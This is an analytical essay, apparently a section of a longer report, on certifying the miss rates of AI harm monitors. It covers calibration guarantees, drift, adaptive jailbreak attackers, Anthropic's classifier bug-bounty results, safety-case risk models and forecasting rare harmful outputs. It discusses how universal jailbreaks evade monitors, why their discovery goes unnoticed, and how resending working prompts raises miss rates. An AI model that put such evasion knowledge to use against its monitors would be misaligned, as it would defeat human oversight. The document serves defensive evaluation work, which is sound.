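A small calibration set raises the false alarm rate further because the evaluator has to leave a margin for bad luck in the sample. With 299 examples and no misses allowed, the typical threshold would have a true miss rate of about 0.2% and a false alarm rate of about 6%, which is three times the false alarm rate needed for a 1% miss rate. With 3,000 examples, the 95% rule would allow 20 misses, and the false alarm rate would typically be just under 3%. Collecting more harmful examples is therefore worthwhile even after the evaluator has enough to certify the target.

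### Guarantees on the share of harm missed

Two applications from 2026 bound the miss rate itself. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) monitors a language model's output as it appears. A second model repeatedly scores the unfinished text for safety, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The paper sets this threshold with both the average rule and the high-confidence rule.

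Most of their experiments limit false alarms. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, false alarms stayed within the target, but the monitor always caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations. Its scores came from Llama Guard, which was not specifically trained to judge unfinished conversations. On another dataset, with a scoring model trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all the unsafe cases.

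They used only mathematics problems to test a limit on the miss rate, counting a wrong answer as "unsafe". The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but the false alarm rate was high when that level was low. They knew of no earlier language model monitoring tool that guaranteed a miss rate.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, give such a guarantee for attacks. Their monitors are general-purpose models that answer only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to set a threshold on. An evaluator can instead change the written instruction to the model. Their simpler method generates 20 candidate instructions and tests them all on the same held-out attacks. It keeps the instructions whose upper limit on missed attacks is below the target, then picks the one that lets through the most harmless items.

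Testing 20 candidate thresholds gives 20 chances for a bad one to pass by luck, so each has to pass at one-twentieth of the permitted chance of error. For a 1% target at 95% confidence with no misses, this correction would raise the minimum from 299 attacks to 597. It also applies to a company that tests 20 versions of its monitor on one calibration set.

Their other method rewrites the instruction repeatedly, using the model's mistakes on separate training data and only restricted feedback from the held-out attacks. The simpler method failed to certify any instruction in four of twelve tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model will read. The rewriting method succeeded in all twelve. These were its results with GPT-5.4 mini as the monitor, on a dataset that supplied 903 attacks for certification:

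| Target miss rate, with 90% confidence | Attacks missed in the final test | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% |

Even at the loosest target, the monitor blocks 11% of harmless items, which would be 1.1 million conversations a day at the imaginary service. The achieved miss rates are also well below the targets. Jawad and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of this dataset with another model, GPT-4o mini. At the 20% target, they certified an instruction in 49 of the splits, and the miss rate was below the target in all 49, averaging 9%. A guarantee with 90% confidence allows the miss rate to exceed the target in about five splits, so the guarantee seems quite conservative.

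### Guarantees on harm among all actions

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) guards an AI agent that operates a phone. A model scores the risk of each tap, swipe or typed text before the agent executes it. If the score is above the threshold, another model decides whether to abort, ask the user or have the agent reconsider. *CORA* sets the threshold with the average rule, but the loss it limits is the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed.

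Their target was 5%, and the achieved rate on 1,075 held-out actions was 2.42%, meaning the system executed 26 harmful actions. It rejected only 108 actions. Even if all 108 were harmful, it missed 26 of 134 harmful actions, or 19%. If some of them were harmless, the miss rate was higher. The 2.42% therefore doesn't show that the system did better than that of Jawad and colleagues, who got 14% and 18% at their two looser targets.

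A target of this kind can be easy to meet with no guard at all. Feng and colleagues wrote 150 tasks to test agents on harmful requests, malicious pop-ups and dangerous mistakes. An unguarded agent called AutoGLM executed harmful actions in 3.58% of steps on those tasks, already below 5%. CORA's rate was 4.37%. (The comparison is a little unfair to CORA, which executed far more of the steps. As a share of executed actions, harm fell from 6.4% to 5.3%.)

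When harm is rare, a limit on missed harm as a share of all conversations guarantees little. At the imaginary service, only 0.01% of conversations are harmful, so the service would meet a 1% limit even with its monitor switched off, and the rule would choose the highest threshold available and flag nothing. To imply a miss rate of 1%, the limit would have to be one in a million, and the average rule would then need at least 999,999 randomly chosen, labeled conversations. The elusion rate is related to the miss rate in the same way.

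*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) also averages over all outputs. Its system checks each claim as a language model writes, and has the model go back and rewrite any claim that a guardrail model rates as too risky. The paper certifies an upper limit on the average "unsafe" score of the finished texts. With a target of 10%, the average stayed below the target in every configuration tested. All the test prompts were attempts to get harmful answers, so harmless traffic did not lower the average as it would on a real service.

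A more serious weakness is that the guardrail model is also the judge, so the certificate counts as safe any harm that this model cannot recognize. Kang and colleagues have bounded how unsafe one model rates the outputs. This bound is useful for comparing ways of generating text but gives little information about how much harm gets through.

The denominators of the four guarantees are easy to confuse:

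| Application | What the guarantee limits | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues | Share of wrong mathematics answers missed | Several levels | Within target |
| Jawad and colleagues | Share of attacks missed | 10%, 20%, 30% | 1%, 14%, 18% |
| Feng and colleagues | Harmful executed actions as a share of all actions | 5% | 2.42% |
| Kang and colleagues | Average unsafe score of all outputs | 10% | Below 10% |

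### Harm that changes after calibration

A calibration set does not need to contain every kind of harm. The 1-in-100 argument holds even if the next harmful conversation is of a kind missing from the 99 examples, as long as it comes from the same mixture as they do. The guarantee therefore already allows for the share of harm that is of unseen kinds, provided reviewers would recognize such harm when they read it.

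It does not allow for a change in the mixture. Imagine that a company certifies a 1% miss rate in June, and that by October 5% of the harm on its service is a new kind of scam, half of which the monitor misses. The other 95% is as before, so the miss rate is

$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 3.45\%$$

or about 3.5%. If the monitor missed every case of the new scam, the rate would be almost 6%. Certifying the monitor on 30,000 examples from June instead of 299 would not have helped, because none of them would have been the new scam. Attackers who search for wording that scores low can cause the same kind of change deliberately.

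Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a limit for arbitrary changes, but it adds up the differences between the future item and each calibration example. With 99 examples and a 5% change in the mixture, the limit is far above 100%, which makes it uninformative.

The guarantee can fail even when nothing changes if the examples are not independent. In the hypothetical logs, one spammer sent 82 of the 100 harmful messages, so a calibration set drawn from those logs would mostly test whether the monitor recognizes that spammer. Feng and colleagues faced the same problem with consecutive actions in one phone session, so they kept whole sessions together when splitting their data. An evaluator of a chat monitor could draw one harmful conversation per account, but the guarantee would then apply to accounts rather than conversations.

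A 1% guarantee on the overall miss rate also doesn't hold for each kind of harm. If a kind makes up 1% of all harm, the monitor could miss half of it and add only half a percentage point to the overall miss rate. An evaluator who wants 1% for every kind can calculate a separate threshold for each and use the lowest. For the 90 kinds in the earlier example, that would take at least 99 examples of each, or 8,910 in all, and the lowest threshold would probably cause many false alarms.

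### Reweighting the calibration set

If the mixture has changed in a known way, the evaluator can give more weight to the calibration examples that have become more common. Suppose 360 of 400 harmful examples are in English and 40 are in Spanish, but Spanish now accounts for 30% of harm instead of 10%. Each Spanish example gets a weight of 3, and each English one a weight of 0.78. If $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$, $L_i$ is 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of the new item, the rule becomes

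$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i + w}{\sum_i w_i + w} \le \alpha$$

With one missed Spanish example, the left-hand side for a new Spanish conversation is 6 / 403, or 1.5%. Without the weights, it would have been 0.5%. Because 1.5% is above a 1% target, the evaluator has to lower the threshold for Spanish.

This works only if harmful Spanish conversations are as hard to catch as they were before, and if the evaluator knows the weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a classifier can estimate weights from unlabeled data. But most unlabeled traffic is harmless, so weights estimated from it would mainly reflect which languages harmless users write in. For example, the Spanish share of traffic could triple while the Spanish share of harmful conversations stays the same.

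Feng and colleagues reweight by phone app, which they can count without labels. They cap extreme weights and do not claim that the adjusted threshold keeps the exact guarantee. If people began using the same apps for a different kind of fraud, the weights would not change.

Reweighting cannot help with the new scam, because the calibration set contains no examples of it and no weight can raise a share of zero to 5%.

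### Testing for drift

Evaluators can also check whether a guarantee still holds. Repeating an ordinary significance test every week will eventually produce a false alert, so statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often evaluators check the results. Schirmer and colleagues mention some that use labels and some that don't.

A test on labeled conversations can work like a bet against the claim that the miss rate is at most 1%. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, draws harmful conversations at random, and multiplies the stake by 3.5 for each one the monitor missed and by 0.975 for each one it caught. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at a miss rate of 3.5% divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is 1% or less, the stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the guarantee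 has failed.

If the new scam has raised the miss rate to 3.5%, the stake reaches 20 after an average of about 190 harmful conversations. These must include harm that the monitor missed, in its true proportion, so reviewers at the imaginary service would need to read nearly 2 million random conversations to find them. By then the scammers may well have moved on to something else.

Tests without labels take much less work, because a computer can compare this week's scores or topics with those from the calibration period. They can detect large changes, such as a new language or a new group of customers, after which the company should recalibrate. But they are unlikely to detect the new scam, because it accounts for only 50 of the service's 10 million conversations a day, and the half that the monitor misses score in the same range as harmless conversations.

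## Testing against attackers who adapt

The new scam in the last example got past the monitor by chance. An attacker can get past it on purpose by trying different approaches until one works, then reusing it. The monitor's miss rate for that attacker depends on how much effort they have put in. Companies try to measure this effort by paying red-teamers to attack the monitor and recording what they achieve and how long it takes.

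### How one success changes the miss rate

Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 harmful requests and the monitor flags them all. The attacker then finds a method that evades the monitor nine times in ten, uses it for another 1,000 requests and posts it online, where 100 people copy it.

| Stage | Harmful requests | Passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a method | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Reusing the method | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
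| Copying by 100 others | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Total | 21,000 | 9,900 | 47% |

The monitor is the same in every stage. An evaluator who averaged the first two stages would report a miss rate of 8%, which does not match the rate in either stage.

A simple model makes the role of effort explicit. Suppose that attackers find a working method at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, that the method gets a share $s$ of requests through, and that the monitor misses nothing before then. After $T$ hours of searching, the expected miss rate on their next requests is

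$$m(T) = s\,(1 - e^{-\lambda T})$$

If $\lambda$ is one per 1,000 hours and $s$ is 90%, a lone attacker who searches for 40 hours can expect a miss rate of 3.5%. If 100 attackers each search for 40 hours and share what they find, $T$ is 4,000 hours and the miss rate is 88%.

By contrast, when a random hardware fault such as a drifting torque sensor goes undetected in one car, the same fault does not become more likely in other cars.

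### Two early tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most companies about tests of this kind. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes monitors that read a model's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most of the target questions in a domain. Anthropic focused on these because it assumed, as its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains, that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build such a weapon.

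In the first test, which ended before February 2025, 183 active participants tried to get a prototype guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. They spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic revised the system and invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In an earlier automated test of the revised system, only 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts had succeeded, compared with 86% when the classifiers were off. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. Each of the four spent at least 33 hours, and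 the average was 50.

The conditions favored the attackers in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a real service it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

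*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. The oldest has separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The second has an "exchange classifier", which checks each output together with the input that led to it. The third puts a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses much more. In the fourth, built for production, a detector that uses very little compute checks the guarded model's internal activations and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier.

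Participants again had eight questions, and the maximum payout was between $25,000 and $35,000 depending on the campaign. Language models used answers from a model without safeguards to write a marking scheme for each question. An answer passed if it got at least half the score of the unguarded model's answer. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions.

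The intervals below are exact 95% Poisson intervals, the usual choice for counts of rare events:

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

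(Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, gives the same count for the production system.)

All four intervals overlap, but that does not rule out a real difference between the systems. If the production system were as easy to break as the oldest one, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities testers found in the two systems would be in the production system. In the three newer designs combined, testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. If the newer designs were as easy to break as the oldest, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so they are probably harder to break. The counts provide almost no evidence about how the three newer designs rank.

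Even these figures overstate the precision, because a Poisson interval assumes each query has the same independent chance of success, but one participant may send thousands of small variations and then find two related vulnerabilities in a week. The test also changed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the questions, showed participants the old questions with their marking schemes, and paid more for universal attacks. The guarded models were different too. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the rate.

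The denominator includes only participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else. The cutoff would also leave out an attacker skilled enough to set off the classifiers on 5% or fewer of their queries.

Many of the 198,000 queries were failed experiments, and a vulnerability only counted if it worked on at least six questions, so 1 in 198,000 is not a miss rate. The two measures can differ widely. In the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic tested a system on a set of individually successful attacks from earlier bounty testing. The system blocked 93.1% of them and missed about 7%, although testers had found no universal jailbreak for it in thousands of hours.

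A pass-or-fail grade also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on a set of very hard science questions. One cut the guarded model's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and the other cut it to 32%. An attacker who gets an answer past the monitor may get a worse one, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

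### Hours as a second measure

Discovery time is closer to what a company wants to know, but the published times are hard to compare. On the oldest system, four of the 13 vulnerabilities worked on all eight questions, and participants reported taking 27 hours on average to find them. The exchange classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours. Bounty participants found none for the two later systems. High-risk vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average to find on the two-stage system, and the only one on the production system took 30 hours.

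By that measure, the production system looks no better than the two-stage one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, meaning somebody broke each of the other three faster. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a lone discovery, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

These averages also leave out everyone who failed. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took the person who found it 30 hours. The group's rate of one discovery per 1,736 hours describes a typical participant, while the 30 hours describes a very good or lucky one. The group's rate is also extremely uncertain, with a 95% interval from one discovery per 310 hours to one per 69,000. If each participant's hours were published, a statistician could treat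 those who gave up as not having succeeded yet, as medical researchers do with patients who leave a trial.

The amount of attacking done in an hour also varies. The 198,000 attempts averaged one every 32 seconds, but someone running many AI agents at once could make attempts much faster.

### What a test with no success supports

In 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found an attack on the two-stage system that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They give no result from those experts for the production system, so the bounty is the only evidence behind its record of no universal jailbreaks.

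In Anthropic's first test, all 183 participants failed, over 3,000 hours of attempts. By the rule of three, the discovery rate could still have been as high as one per 1,000 hours, and up to 1.6% of people like the participants might have been able to succeed. In the public test that followed, four of 339 participants (1.2%) succeeded on every question, in about 3,700 hours. This was not a rerun, because the classifiers, questions and participants had changed, but even if nothing had changed, the second result would not have contradicted the first.

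The number of participants probably matters more than the number of hours they spend. Suppose one person in 500 can break a system within 30 hours and nobody else can break it at all. A test with 183 participants then has a 69% chance of including no such person, and extra hours from the same participants would not help. The public test had 13,960 users, and a population of that size would include about 28 such people.

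A clean test therefore supports a statement like "183 people, offered up to $15,000 and allowed these tools, spent 3,000 hours on these ten questions without finding a universal jailbreak." Readers can ask whether the attackers they worry about are more skilled, better paid or more numerous. The test does not measure how much harm the monitor misses in ordinary traffic, because it excludes ordinary users and may also exclude the attackers who matter most.

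### Disputes about what counts as a jailbreak

The same difficulty has arisen with newer models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. A company that counts jailbreaks needs a rule, set in advance, for what qualifies as one.

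Anthropic later published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, where each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can find out about it. The first factor can change while the model stays the same. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score 0.

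How much a miss matters depends on what the monitor does when it flags something. The system card for Fable 5 says that when the classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A user who evades the classifiers therefore gains whatever Fable 5 can do that Opus 4.8 cannot. The card reports internal and external red-teaming of these safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a similar arrangement. The model released for general use has added safeguards, and a second version, Mythos 5.1, has a different level of safeguards.

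### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for building a safety case for misuse safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that third parties collect or check some of the evidence.

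*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work out how many hours of resistance are enough, which these steps do not determine. Its example is a hypothetical developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent evading safeguards. A separate test measures how much time account bans would add. The developer combines the curves into an estimate of $E(r)$, the time needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards.

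The next step is a model of the attackers. The annual risk is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the expected damage from a success, $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt has succeeded after time $t$. Safeguards delay success. If an attacker with an unguarded model makes $Q$ requests a day, then

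$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker using the guarded assistant has the same chance of success after a given number of answers as one using an unguarded assistant, but gets those answers later. The risk the assistant adds is $R$ with the guarded assistant minus $R$ with no assistant.

In an invented case, attackers make 20 attempts a year. With an unguarded model, an attacker needs 300 answers and gets 3 a day, so finishing takes 100 days and gives a 10% chance of success. We assume that anyone who stops earlier fails. Evading the safeguards adds 60 days. One attacker in five would persist for 100 days, but only one in 20 would persist for 160. Without an assistant, attackers would succeed 0.05 times a year.

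| Situation | Days needed | Successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Safeguards, each attacker works alone | 160 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Same, but one attacker in 10 persists | 160 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Safeguards, working method available online | 102 | about 0.40 | about 0.35 |

The third row shows how much the added risk depends on $f(t)$. Red-teaming doesn't show how long real attackers would persist, so the developer has to ask experts, and changing their estimate from one in 20 to one in 10 triples the added risk. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote in its 2025 report that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk are not currently feasible,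 and it relied on a mostly qualitative argument.

### The time it takes to notice a jailbreak

The fourth row is a bigger problem because the model counts the effort of evading the safeguards separately for each attacker, but only the first one has to make that effort if the method becomes public. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the developer keep testing after release, offer bounties, buy jailbreaks on black markets and fix dangerous weaknesses within a month. When they simulate a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly, with their example settings, risk crosses the acceptable limit three months later, so they consider a one-month deadline short enough.

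The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one month begins only when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the developer has two months to notice it. This seems the weakest step in the argument, because an attacker with a private method has a strong reason to keep it secret. The bounty program for the two-stage system found no universal jailbreak although experts elsewhere could find one, and its results would have been the same if those experts had been criminals.

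The size of a bounty affects which jailbreaks people report to the developer. Anthropic calculated that its top bounty of $26,000 for about 50 hours' work came to $520 an hour, and said it would watch for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than that elsewhere. The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying switched on. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the classifiers for biological weapons were off for about eleven months.

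Fixing a jailbreak seems easier than finding out about it. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into production could take days. The result shows that training on known attacks helps against similar ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifiers, so the result doesn't show how long someone would need to get past the new one.

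Anthropic expected in 2025 that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in five to ten, or less. If such a jailbreak worked nine times in ten, the miss rate averaged over all days would be between 9% and 18%, or lower. But attackers can wait for a day when a jailbreak works. Fixing jailbreaks quickly would still interrupt a project that needs months of help, the case Anthropic had in mind, but it does much less against harm that takes a single answer. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause harm.

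### Forecasting from a small test to a large service

A test may cover a few thousand requests, while a large service answers billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the failures that appear only at the larger scale. They use the fact that a model's answers vary. A request that gets a refusal 9,999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. The chance that one attempt gets a harmful answer is the request's elicitation probability. (Their work concerns models rather than monitors, but an evaluator could use the chance that a model gives a harmful answer and the monitor passes it.)

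The more requests people send, the higher the elicitation probability of the worst one is likely to be. If $q(n)$ is the level that one request in $n$ exceeds, statistical theory about extreme values suggests, under certain conditions, that for large $n$

$$-\ln q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. The method estimates both from the ten highest probabilities in a test. Suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in $10^6$, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in $10^4$. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula extends the pattern:

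| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Small errors in the test produce larger errors in the forecast. If the second measurement had been 1 in 100,000, the last forecast would have been 1 in 780, so a tenfold change in the measurement changes the forecast fiftyfold.

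Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. To save computing time, most experiments measured only the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way to say the same thing.

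Measuring elicitation probabilities directly is expensive. At 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing nothing harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get usable estimates at about that level from 500 samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

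$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model labels answer $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. This is the same correction that score-weighted sampling makes for suspicious items. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually could not use it on a commercial service.

They also tested persistence alone, using 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. The small model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Part of that increase may come from errors by the judge. If it wrongly labeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63% of requests that got only harmless answers would appear to have at least one harmful answer. The risk to a real service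 also depends on its monitor, which may flag the account long before the ten-thousandth try.

Rewording a request can matter as much as repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one request to Qwen2.5-7B raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. They used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because nearly every original request had paraphrases in both groups and the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first.

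Both forecasting methods assume that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues limit their misuse experiments to attackers who do not adapt. An attacker can break that assumption by resending whatever worked. In the example with a million requests, the average elicitation probability is about one in a million, but the worst request succeeds one time in 15. Anyone who finds that request, or gets it from someone who did, has a better-than-even chance of a harmful answer within 11 tries.

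## Turning the evidence into a coverage claim

By this stage an evaluator has a miss rate from sampled traffic, a range that reflects disputed labels, an estimate of the unseen share and a record of what red-teamers tried. A coverage claim combines these results into a statement that other people can check and, if it is wrong, disprove. Hardware engineers can state coverage as one percentage because they rely on five premises. Semantic monitoring doesn't fully satisfy any of them, so a claim about a harm monitor has to be longer.

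### The five premises compared

| Premise | Does it hold for semantic harm? | Substitute | Cost of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable condition stands in for the danger | No | A dated harm policy and a judge | The miss rate changes with the policy and the judge |
| The list of failure modes is closed, with known rates | No | A random sample of traffic and an estimate of the unseen share | Millions of labels, and no count of harms that reviewers can't recognize |
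| Engineers can inject the faults | Partly | Written test cases and red-team prompts | Test harms may be easier to catch than real ones |
| The causes of failure do not adapt | No | Paid attackers whose effort the company records | The result applies only to that effort |
| The monitor is simple enough to verify | No | Statistical tests on held-out harm | New tests for every version |

Monitoring of physical systems has weaknesses too. Flight 903's monitor checked a poor stand-in for danger, and the engineer's table for the torque sensor left out the frozen reading. The evaluator of a chat monitor has an advantage on this second premise, because dangerous hardware failures are too rare to sample, while the imaginary service has 1,000 harmful conversations a day. A random sample of its traffic can therefore include harms that nobody listed.

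Learned monitors are also much easier to test. Red-teamers sent 198,000 queries to Anthropic's production system, and a company can replay a set of that size against each new version. By contrast, the 90% coverage in the power steering example came from a table in the standard, not from a test of that monitor. Hardware engineers do have the advantage that nobody disputes whether a grounded wire is a fault.

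Some safety engineers have stopped relying on the last two premises. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend that makers of self-driving vehicles include attackers in their hazard analysis and review it when they learn of new threats. They also warn that it may be impossible to verify that some learned components, such as vision systems, have the properties that matter for safety. A monitor that has to judge meaning probably has the same problem.

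### One complete claim

Suppose that the imaginary chat service ran one version of its monitor from July to September 2026, and that the monitor passed about 919 million conversations. Reviewers read 4 million of these, chosen at random, and 20,000 of the flagged ones. One person reads each conversation and refers anything doubtful to a panel of five. The panel confirms 40 misses among the passed conversations and 1,652 catches among the flagged ones. The company could then publish this:

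> From July 1 to September 30, 2026, version 7 of our monitor missed an estimated 10% of the conversations that broke version 4 of our harm policy, dated June 1, 2026 (interval 7% to 14%, with 95% confidence in the upper end). The claim covers text conversations on the public chat service and excludes voice, business customers and contractors' platforms. We counted a conversation as harmful if at least three of five trained reviewers said it was. The estimate would be 3% if all five had to agree, and 33% if one vote were enough. About 7% of harm (3% to 11%) belongs to kinds that do not appear in our random sample of 400 harms. Separately, 150 paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking version 7, for rewards of up to $20,000, and found no universal jailbreak for our ten test questions. We make no claim about more skilled or more persistent attackers, or about harm that our reviewers would not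 recognize.

The 400 harms are the 40 misses plus 360 catches, chosen so that misses and catches appear in the same proportion as in the traffic.

At one minute per conversation, reading the sample would take 67,000 hours, or a year's work for about forty people. With a tenth of that sample, the company would expect to find four misses, and the upper limit would rise from 14% to about 23%.

Published claims are usually shorter. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons detected 94.8% of them in preliminary tests on synthetic data, a miss rate of 5.2%, with no false positives. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. If every error was a miss, about 73% of the test questions concerned weapons (3.8 / 5.2), whereas Anthropic describes such conversations as rare in real use. The 5.2% miss rate therefore applies to the synthetic test set. To extend it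 to real traffic, Anthropic would need most of the other items in the longer claim.

### Which figures belong in one bound

The evaluator can combine the sampling errors in the two counts to put an upper limit on the miss rate. Finding 40 harmful conversations among 4 million unflagged ones implies at most 136 misses a day, and finding 1,652 among 20,000 flagged ones implies at least 859 catches a day. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. If both hold, the miss rate is at most 136 / (136 + 859), or 14%.

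The bound can also allow for misses that reviewers overlooked, if the evaluator measures this on the right harms. Suppose the company collects 200 harmful conversations that the monitor missed and that came to light through complaints or police inquiries. It hides them in the reviewers' sample, and the reviewers recognize 180, so their recall on such harm is at least about 84%. With three limits, each has to hold with 98.3% confidence. Write $M$ for the upper limit on misses found, $r$ for the lower limit on recall and $H$ for the lower limit on catches. The bound is then

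$$m \le \frac{M/r}{M/r + H} = \frac{139/0.84}{139/0.84 + 855} \approx 16\%$$

This assumes that reviewers recognize the monitor's other misses about as easily as they recognize the 200. If nobody ever complains about conversations written in a private code, the bound does not account for them.

The other figures should stay out of the bound:

- The range from 3% to 33% comes from different definitions of harm, and no probability says which definition is right.
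- Adding the 7% unseen share would count some harm twice, because the random sample of traffic already includes rare kinds. The company needs that figure only if it retrains the monitor and then relies on test cases.
- The red-team result would need a forecast of how much future harm will come from people with a working jailbreak. If it were 5%, and the jailbreak worked nine times in ten, the miss rate would rise from 10% to 14%. But nobody can estimate that 5% from 3,000 hours without a success.

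### What would void the claim

Some evidence would show that the claim was wrong when the company made it. If a later search found more than about 12,500 missed harmful conversations from those three months (136 a day for 92 days), the 14% limit would be false. The claim would also be wrong if part of the public traffic had bypassed the monitor.

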